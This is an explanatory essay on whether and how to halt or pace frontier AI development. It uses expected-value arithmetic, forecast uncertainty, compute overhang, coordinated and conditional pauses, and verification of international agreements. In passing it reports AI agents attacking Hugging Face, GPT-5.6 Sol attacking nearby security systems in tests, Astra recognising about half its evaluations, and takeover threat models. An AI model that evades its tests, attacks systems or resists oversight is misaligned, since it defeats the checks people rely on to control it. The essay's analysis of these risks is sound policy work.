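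What a halt would sacrifice depends on what stops. Rodriguez points out that people could keep using today's models, so the loss would be a delay in getting better ones. Amodei thinks that loss is large because he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Companies would also lose ground to rivals. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, though the essay announcing the delay also proposed new laws, which may have moved the price.

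### How large the loss has to be

The four premises combine into one inequality. A halt pays when

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm if nobody halts, L is the loss if it happens, s is the share of the expected loss that the halt averts, and C is the cost of halting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 5% and the halt would avert half of the expected loss. Then p × s is 0.025, and the halt pays if the loss is more than 40 times the cost. At a probability of 50%, the loss would only have to be more than four times the cost.

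If the swarm in Amodei's hypothetical did $500 billion of damage, a 5% chance of it would justify a halt costing up to $12.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so stopping the whole industry for a year would probably cost far more. Supporters of a long halt therefore need either a much higher probability or a much worse outcome. That is why they talk mostly about losing control of AI altogether, and why the debate is so often about events that have never happened.

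The probability p is the chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, multiplied by the chance that severe harm follows. A forecaster who is 90% sure of when the model will cross the threshold may still have a p of 5% or less.

### Why a vague forecast can favour acting early

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a forecaster expects a model to reach the threshold in 18 months, with an 80% chance that it happens between 8 and 40 months from now. Suppose also that the safeguards need 12 months. In the central forecast, the safeguards are ready six months early, but the model might reach the threshold before then.

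The interval fits a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. On that logarithmic scale, 9 months and 36 months are equally far from the median of 18, since one is half the median and the other is twice it. This distribution suits such forecasts because errors about growth rates multiply.

1. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations on each side of the median. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore ln(40/8) / 2.56, or 0.63.
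2. The safeguards arrive at 12 months, and ln(12/18) is −0.41. Dividing by 0.63 gives −0.65, so 12 months is 0.65 standard deviations below the median.
3. In a bell curve, 26% of the probability lies below that point.

There is a 26% chance that the threshold comes before the safeguards. If the forecaster halves the spread without moving the median, the 80% interval narrows to 12 to 27 months and the chance falls to 10%, so the more precise forecast makes a halt look less necessary.

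The next table repeats the calculation for safeguards that take other lengths of time.

| Time the safeguards need | Chance the threshold comes first, wide forecast (8–40 months) | Chance the threshold comes first, narrow forecast (12–27 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 26% | 10% |
| 18 months | 50% | 50% |
| 24 months | 68% | 82% |

Uncertainty about when a dangerous capability will arrive strengthens the case for acting early if people expect the safeguards to be ready in time, because the capability could arrive sooner than forecast. If they expect the safeguards to be late, a vague forecast is better news than a precise one, since it leaves a greater chance that the capability will arrive after the safeguards are ready.

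Suppose an unprotected crossing has a one in five chance of leading to severe harm. Then p is about 5% with the wide forecast and about 2% with the narrow one. To justify a halt, the loss must be about 40 times the cost in the first case, as before, and about 100 times in the second.

Uncertainty about the harm, by contrast, can be a reason to wait. If the chance of harm after a crossing is equally likely to be zero or 40%, the expected loss is the same as if everyone were sure it was 20%, but finding out which is true would be valuable. With the wide forecast, the chance of crossing the threshold in the next six months is only 4%, so waiting six months for research would add little risk, provided that a halt would work as well then as it would today.

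A spread this wide also leaves a 10% chance that the threshold is more than 40 months away. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one with no fallback if things take longer.

### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may cause harm before they act. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the same dilemma and warns that research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. As a partial answer, he proposes that companies adopt rough commitments now and revise them often, as they do with their products.

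Amodei's demands grew during 2026. In June he wanted mandatory tests for the most serious risks and said more aggressive rules might be necessary later, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September he asked the industry to slow down, and in November he outlined a law.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what developers would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the inequality, he thinks s, the share of the loss that a delay averts, was close to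 zero in 2023 and is now large. This argument holds without a precise date for the threshold, as long as the threshold is close enough for the extra time to matter.

Amodei still opposes a halt. He wrote in November that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, a Bulgarian report on the September essay, says that he ranked a broad slowdown or temporary stop as the hardest kind of international agreement to reach, and thought it unlikely soon because countries couldn't easily verify compliance.

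Paul Christiano does call for a pause. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In his lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he gives roughly even odds of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can't stop them, if developers build the technology as quickly and easily as they can. In his view, the July incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and weren't aiming to take over completely.

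In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as estimating about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Christiano puts the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that would slow them significantly. At a 10% risk, a halt that would avert half the harm from losing control is justified if that harm is more than 20 times the harm from halting, which hardly anyone would dispute in the case of a takeover.

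Christiano's main reason for acting now is that stopping will become harder. If a company builds a very powerful model and then holds it back, somebody may steal the model or the techniques behind it. The company would then be in a close race with a less careful developer, and stopping would let that developer get ahead. He also expects that companies' risk assessments wouldn't detect problems in time. He would therefore pause work on better algorithms until security and alignment have caught up. If he is right, the earlier estimate that six months of waiting adds a 4% risk is too low, because a halt called in six months would avert less risk than one called today.

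Häggström reaches a stronger conclusion, that not knowing where the danger lies is enough to justify a halt. He imagines driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and argues that the driver should stop because slowing to 50 km/h would not be safe. After reading Amodei's November essay, he thought 85 km/h would have described the proposed slowdown more fairly than 50.

The canyon metaphor shows why not knowing where the threshold lies is no reason to feel safe, but it leaves out most of the disagreement about a halt. In the metaphor, everyone knows that the canyon exists and that driving over the edge is fatal, the driver loses almost nothing by stopping, and there are no other cars. People who oppose a halt usually doubt that at least one of these assumptions holds for AI.

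### Probabilities that nobody can check

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a number such as 5% or 50% has no authority by itself. A forecaster could support it in three ways:

- **From past cases.** Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from data on similar drivers. No set of similar events exists for human extinction caused by AI.
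- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
- **From judgement.** In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

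To justify a halt that would avert half the loss, the loss must be at least 67 times the cost of the halt at the experts' 3%, and at least 526 times at the forecasters' 0.38%. The loss from extinction is so large that a halt would pass either test, but so would almost any other measure against almost any imaginable catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence is.

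A good track record doesn't help either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is the same except that he never gives a probability below 1%. The second greatly exaggerates rare risks, but it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from their scores that the first is better.

Their other objection is political. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want the restrictions bear the burden of evidence. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible.

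Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to the first premise. They think that forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores, are achievable and that a good record in making them has some value. But they consider a high score weak evidence of AI's effects in the world, since exam results don't even predict whether AI will replace workers. They mainly reject the inference from a high score to a catastrophe.

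Christiano agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on the central point. He told his audience that there is no quantitative model or reference class for a takeover, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. He thinks people must act on their opinions anyway. A reader who commented under the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or in Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that it would increase the risk.

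The remaining dispute is over who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor treat building AI as a freedom, so the people who want to restrict it must make their case, while Christiano treats it as a danger to everyone else. Other industries have settled this question in different ways. In Karnofsky's example, operators of nuclear plants routinely carry out extensive risk assessments, and nobody expects their neighbours to prove that the plant is unsafe.

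In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence. They expect how fast people and organisations change to determine how quickly AI affects the world. If they are right, there is more time between a high score and severe harm than Christiano thinks, and society can use that time to build defences. They call this resilience the most neglected protection against AI risk.

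### What a false alarm costs

A halt can be justified even if it would usually turn out to have been unnecessary. In the 18-month example, the safeguards would have been ready first in 74% of cases. With p at 5%, no severe harm would have followed in 95% of them. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the halt had been necessary, because they couldn't observe what would have happened without it, so its supporters couldn't disprove critics' claims that it was a false alarm.

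In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects that if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, some people will use that to dismiss all concern about AI. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility in that case, about as much as Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016, would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won.

Suppose Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year and a sceptic gives it 2%. A year without it is about 1.5 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast (98% against 67%). That is modest evidence for the sceptic's view, though several such years in a row would add up. Christiano's estimate also assumes that nobody slows down, so if developers do, the year won't test his forecast.

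A poorly justified government halt has other drawbacks. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira, who hosts a show about the dangers of AI, called the reasoning behind the US government's June 2026 ban on the model "boneheaded". He still welcomed the ban as a precedent because it proved that the government could act. One of his hosts agreed about the precedent but warned that such unstructured regulation looks selective and vengeful and makes technology companies mistrust the government. That mistrust could make it harder to call a well-founded halt later.

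Someone must also hold the power to call a halt. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's November proposal for this reason, according to Freedom Bunker. He complained that the essay devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to end up writing the rules and shutting out newcomers.

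### Stopping now, or stopping when a test says so

Much of the waste in a false alarm comes from halting before anyone knows the threshold is close. A conditional pause avoids some of that waste. In the 18-month example, training would continue while the safeguards were built, and would stop only if a test showed the threshold was two months away.

An unconditional halt would last 12 months, until the safeguards were ready. The test would trigger a halt in the 34% of cases where the threshold would otherwise arrive within 14 months. That halt would also end at month 12, and its length averaged over all cases would be about a month and a half. If the test always works, halting only when it triggers gives the same protection with about an eighth of the average delay.

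Tests can fail because models may recognise them and hold back, testers may not draw out the full ability, or progress may jump past the warning level. The next table shows how large the loss must be, as a multiple of the cost of the 12-month halt, for stopping now to be the better choice. It assumes that a halt's cost is proportional to its length and keeps the one in five chance of harm.

| How often the test misses the approach to the threshold | Stopping now is better if the loss is more than |
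|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 340 times the cost |
| 1 time in 5 | 170 times the cost |
| 1 time in 2 | 70 times the cost |

The choice therefore depends heavily on how much people trust the test. Someone who expects a loss of 100 times the cost should prefer the conditional pause if the test fails one time in five, but should stop now if it fails half the time. Rodriguez's account of Astra, in which the model recognised about half of the tests, is a strong argument for stopping early. Christiano's worry about theft strengthens that argument, because the table assumes that a later halt would be as effective as one now.

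Conditional pauses have two advantages that the table leaves out. They let researchers study more capable models before development stops, and companies find them easier to accept because no company has to give up anything until a model fails the test. An unconditional halt is simpler and gives developers less to manipulate.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note, gives a worked-out trigger for automated AI research. It counts AI that would triple the speed of a company's *software progress* as very dangerous, where software progress means the improvement that comes from better methods and not from more compute. If the compute needed to train a given model had been halving every year, it would now halve every four months, an eightfold fall in a year. The note proposes two warning signs:

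- The company makes three years' worth of software progress, at the pace of 2020 to 2023, in 18 months, and AI is plausibly the cause. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough.
- AI can carry out many research tasks by itself, which guards against an acceleration too sudden for the first sign to catch. A company might set ten tasks and treat five successes as the warning.

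A company that saw either sign would pause unless it already had strong protective measures. These include security that could stop a government from stealing the model, monitoring good enough to catch a misaligned AI tampering with its successors, and a responsible outside body to approve major decisions. The threshold for pausing is double speed, which leaves a margin before the danger at triple speed.

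METR's November estimate bears on whether the first sign has appeared at Anthropic. By Cotra's arithmetic, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. That increase would reach Forethought's warning level and might even reach the danger level. But METR compared Anthropic with its own pace from March 2024, not the pace of 2020 to 2023, and extra compute for experiments may explain part of the increase. The evidence Anthropic redacted includes estimates of software progress that could settle the question.

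Companies' own scaling policies are also conditional, and Karnofsky defends them as first drafts. He expects them to be vague and poorly justified at first, and suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its policy and whether it answers the open questions. Their weakness is that each company writes its own trigger and can also write the exceptions. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Forethought's proposal has a similar exception for a company that would fall behind a clearly less cautious rival. If every company has such an exception, they can all lower their standards to those of the least careful company.

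### What outsiders need to see

A forecast is *legible* if outsiders can check its data, method, threshold and error range. METR's time horizons come close, because METR published its data and outsiders such as Ge and colleagues could reanalyse it. Publishing the threshold in advance stops a company from deciding after the test that it meant a higher score. The error range matters as much as the date. Without it, nobody could have worked out the example's 26% chance that the safeguards arrive too late, because "about 18 months" is compatible with almost any probability.

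How easy a forecast must be for outsiders to understand and check depends on who has to obey the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using forecasts privately. Anthropic can delay its own training run because of numbers that only its staff have seen. But a government that imposes a halt on every company has to justify it to people who will lose money or forgo a treatment, and it can't do that with evidence it isn't allowed to show.

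METR could not publish most of its evidence about Anthropic, so its conclusions are weaker evidence for everyone else. In the earlier invented example, METR's report was 60% likely if a superhuman AI researcher was due by the end of 2027 and 10% likely if not. That ratio of 6 moved the forecaster from 15% to about 50%. Now suppose the forecaster can't see the evidence and thinks there is a one in five chance that METR would have reached the same conclusions whether or not such a researcher was due by then. The ratio falls to 2.4, and the forecaster should move only to 30%.

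Redaction also leaves the evidence for a halt with the company that would have to stop. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was safely out of reach. According to KSL, METR said the public version understated the acceleration.

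Anthropic has a real reason for the redactions, since publishing exactly why progress sped up could bring the danger closer, but they limit what the public can check. Outside evaluators are the usual compromise, because they can see the evidence and vouch for the conclusion. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under terms Anthropic announced in October, six METR staff have roughly the same access as the company's internal risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was removed. The METR staff can't see model architecture or customer data, and AI companies still choose their own evaluators.

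A company can publish some useful figures without revealing much about how it makes progress. In September, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development tasks that Claude led with only general human direction had risen from zero in February to about 26%. A version of Claude did the grading using an outside company's scoring system, and people then checked the results. Anthropic said any leading developer could publish such figures regularly using a public method. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) had already listed benchmark results and survey data among the things companies should share.

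A conditional pause needs even less disclosure. If the rule is public and precise, an evaluator who has seen all the evidence only has to report whether the company has met the rule's condition. Anthropic's threshold was worded too loosely for that, so even with the private evidence, METR could say only that the company might have crossed it by mid-July.

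## Would a halt called in advance reduce the danger?

In the inequality for when a halt is worthwhile, s is the share of the expected loss that the halt averts. Even if a forecast correctly predicts when a dangerous capability will arrive, s can be close to zero or negative, because chips, rivals' capabilities and safety research keep changing while training is stopped.

People have argued about this since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The request was a compromise among people who wanted different things. The organisers of an online debate later that year could not find anyone to defend exactly that pause. Companies probably needed about six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

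Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the debate that a pause would backfire. She expected progress to jump once the limits were lifted, work to move to countries outside the agreement, and alignment research to stall for lack of new models to study. A successful worldwide pause worried her even more, because she put the chance that it would lead to tyranny at 30–40%, compared with a 1–2% risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. Another participant replied that nobody was proposing a short pause followed by a return to no limits. Supporters wanted to keep AI development paused while governments negotiated lasting rules.

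### What builds up during a halt

A *compute overhang* is computing power that developers could have used for training but didn't. Factories keep making chips during a halt, so the overhang grows.

Suppose the largest training run takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when a one-year halt begins, and usable compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the rule that applies after the halt.

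| Limit on the largest run after the halt | When the halt ends (FLOP) | A year later (FLOP) | Back on the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | At once |
| May grow tenfold a year | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | After 28 months |
| May grow fivefold a year | 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Never |

If a 12-month halt ends with no limit on how fast training runs can grow, a model due in month 6 arrives just after month 12, and a model due in month 18 arrives on time. The halt then delays only the dangers that would have appeared while it lasted. If a limit keeps runs from growing faster than they did before the halt, later models stay a year behind schedule.

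Better methods can make the jump larger. If they keep cutting the compute needed threefold a year, the first run after the halt would have fifteen times the effective compute of the last one before it. Whether methods keep improving depends on what the halt covers. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, methods improve only through experiments, so a ban on experiments would stop the improvement, while a ban on large runs alone would free chips for more experiments.

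A one-year halt would create only a modest overhang. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured in the Llama models, a year's fivefold rise in compute adds about half a normal year's gain in ability. With better methods included, the jump is close to one normal year of progress arriving at once. Longer halts are more worrying. After three years, compute alone would jump 125-fold, which is outside the hundredfold range in which Schaeffer and colleagues found forecasts reliable, so nobody could forecast the new model's abilities well.

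### Rivals who keep going

If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year, another company builds the dangerous model three months later than the leader would have. A halt by one company therefore delays the danger by its lead at most, and it may hand the lead to a less careful developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI leaders agree they may need to slow down, but that none can do it alone. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

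In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, published *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme to remove this penalty. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and tells the others, who pause too. They resume when they have analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if tests revealed sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

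Under the GovAI scheme, a halt depends on a test result rather than on a fixed date like the six-month letter's, and a company that reports a danger no longer falls behind. But the leading company still has the most to lose from a general stop, so it has a reason not to look too hard for dangers. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products. In a September 2026 letter, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws nevertheless called on the companies to coordinate their pace, which they described as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

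Countries face the same problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods. The group also thinks the US could lengthen its lead by slowing down while tightening security, since China could otherwise steal the most capable models soon after American companies build them.

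### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

According to its own posts, OpenAI paused work in response to two events. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its upcoming model Astra had played no part in that attack, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI then paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

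On 18 August the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller training runs continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company used the time to cut risky workloads off from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended automated monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Before the incident, it had monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the monitored work.

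OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. As evidence, it cited tests that gave models hard hacking tasks and tempted them to attack nearby security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra could recognise about half of its tests, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI released Astra in September, and the system card (2026) describes it as the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

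The case supports only the claim that a short halt can reduce danger when the developer already knows which safeguards are missing and can build them in weeks. Isolating networks fits that description, but finding out whether a model is aligned does not, as the testers' doubts about Astra showed. The halt also followed an attack and a test result, so it provides little evidence about halts based on forecasts.

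### More time for safety research, or fewer models to study

Belrose expected a pause to return safety research to the conditions that existed before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers at that time had no general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, much of which she thinks misled the field. A commenter replying to *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* disagrees, writing that very little effort has gone into theory and that developers could resume slowly if they turned out to need stronger models.

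Belrose was writing about the models of 2023. Amodei's case for slowing is that today's give researchers much more to study.

It is unclear whether lessons from today's models will apply to stronger ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people who wrote Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown, says that if the world had paused for years before anyone invented the transformer, researchers would have had to throw most of their findings away. It also argues that a five-year slowdown could reduce risk more than a ten-year one if developers spend it using capable AI for safety research and choosing safer designs that need more compute. A badly timed pause could leave the world worse off by using up political support and lead time while chips accumulate.

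In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof rejects a complete stop because it would be hard to time. Nobody knows when the critical period will begin, and pausing early would also prevent people from learning more about its timing. The post recommends limits that rise over time, at a rate regulators can change.

### From the employees' letter to rules for pacing

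The July 2026 employees' statement called for governments to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Mowshowitz). Its signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, according to Fortune (2026). Some leaders of the companies that the 2023 letter had asked to stop therefore supported having a way to slow down.

In August, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, examined the statement's reasoning in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It found some evidence for the first claim, that companies are close to fully automating AI research. It could not rule out the other two, that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response, but found that both rested more on argument than on data. It also noted that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress, while Epoch AI's did not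 yet.

They define pacing as a conditional rule, in which governments would decide which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, it would have an incentive to move chips and staff to serving customers or to making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than today. Most of their 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as more staff for the government's AI testing centre. They worry that without preparation, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

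The AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation are more specific:

- Stop improving frontier models for a time, for example by making companies spend all their compute on customers.
- Reserve minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Publication discourages them from passing off capability research as safety work, because rivals would benefit too.
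- Let companies use AI for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Cap the risk each company may create, perhaps at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group would start with the first, which is the easiest to enforce, and work towards the last. It is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can replace a company's programmers, but its members disagree about whether to begin now. Starting early gives regulators practice and sets a precedent. It also uses up some of the delay while capabilities are low, when an extra month may be less useful.

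### What the mathematics of pacing adds

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled what a regulator could promise. In the model, a company divides its compute among customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%), and its total compute doubles every six months. The model covers the period from AI that automates all programming to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, figures that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The danger at any moment, as a rate per month, is

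(h + k × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>

Slowing research does not by itself change the total danger from increases in ability, but it lengthens the time spent running each model, which carries its own danger. It therefore helps only if the extra time adds enough to safety knowledge.

The regulator promises to limit the danger to about 4.9% a month across three companies (the *risk ceiling*) and to delay no level of ability by more than 12 months (the *deadline*). The 12 months represent the time a rival needs to catch up. Gan then asks whether anyone can keep both promises.

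1. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research must halve it about 5.8 times.
2. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of how productive that research is. The total is 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 plus 12. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, no rule can keep both promises.

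Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so the regulator has to choose between fixing the level of danger and fixing the dates. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive as estimated and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under rules on compute shares or pauses of fixed length, the danger varies instead. A ceiling can also allow more danger than it seems to, since a 4.9% monthly risk compounds to a 77% chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

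Gan's best-performing policy takes advantage of the overhang. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated, this keeps both promises and cuts the risk from 75% to 8% or less. But the company serves no customers for 30 months, and Gan assumes that its compute keeps growing anyway. A real company without revenue would struggle to buy the chips.

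If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns raise the chance of catastrophe. The minimum shares of compute raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more chips and passes quickly through the dangerous levels. That result depends on the assumption that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. People who fear an overhang think faster steps are more dangerous, and if they are right, the pause could add risk.

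Gan also tested whether waiting for better models to study is worthwhile. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete, the best time for a 12-month pause moves from the start to the tenth month. But waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. In this model, pausing at all matters far more than choosing the best month.

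These percentages can't show that a pause works, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), raises a different doubt about halting. It finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability, though customers lose services worth about two months of normal use. In the main scenario, also slowing capability research lowers the risk by less than one further percentage point. Slowing it becomes the cheaper choice if a company already uses more than about 64% of its compute for research, and one leading company's accounts suggest that it uses at least 73% for purposes other than serving paying customers.

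### Plan A and the problem of checking

An agreement that includes China could last longer than a year. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project recommends, the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would keep scaling slowly under a "verified slowdown". They would publish their research, and rival powers would install devices in each other's data centres to enforce limits on training.

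The Plan A writer quoted above puts the chance of a great future at 95% if the plan goes as described, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on compute, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% leaves out much of what could go wrong. A colleague gives the deal a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. If a failed deal were no better than no deal, the overall chance of a great future would be about 58%, still nearly three times the chance with no slowdown. All these numbers are one group's opinions.

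The compute overhang matters most if the halt breaks down, because both sides would then have ten years of new chips. Plan A proposes building the new American data centres in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips there, so each would destroy its own on leaving the agreement.

How hard it is to check compliance depends on the rule. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors need to know where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling, would rely on tracking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras, if governments let them in. Chips could also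 report their own location, but this needs more technical work.

Ruling out a secret project by counting chips gets harder as the number of chips in the world grows. If a secret project needs 100,000 chips, inspectors must account for 99.5% of the world's chips when there are 20 million, and 99.9% when there are 100 million. Another member of the Plan A team estimates that a well-run Chinese project could hide about 0.5% of the world's compute.

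Counting chips also can't detect better methods. Plan A would address this by publishing research, but a secret project could read it too. Plan A estimates that such a project could use 38% of all progress if companies published their research, and 7% if auditors and researchers worked in isolation. Outsiders would see about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions if companies published, but none under isolation.

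A halt is easier to enforce within one country than internationally. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors working inside the companies could enforce a domestic halt with little preparation. An international halt called without preparation might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

### Deciding when to start again

A pause with a fixed end, like the one in the 2023 letter, ends whether or not anyone has used the time. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which has more than 50,000 signatories according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, instead calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Nobody has said how to measure either condition, so the ban could last indefinitely or end whenever a government declared the conditions met.

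OpenAI's conditions in August were closer to a checklist, at least for security, because an outsider could verify that a workload has no route to the internet. But the company wrote the conditions and decided when it had met them, and its posts don't specify how much evidence of alignment was enough. Plan A has a similar gap. A critic argues in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute, but has no procedures for making decisions.

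The commenter who defended pausing notes that the question of how anyone will know when to resume applies equally to a slowdown, since developers who keep scaling also need to know that the next step is safe. Resuming in steps would at least give them evidence. After a one-year halt, a developer could split the fivefold jump into four increases of about 1.5 times each. Testers could then compare each intermediate model's score with the forecast before allowing the next increase, whereas a single jump would skip those models.
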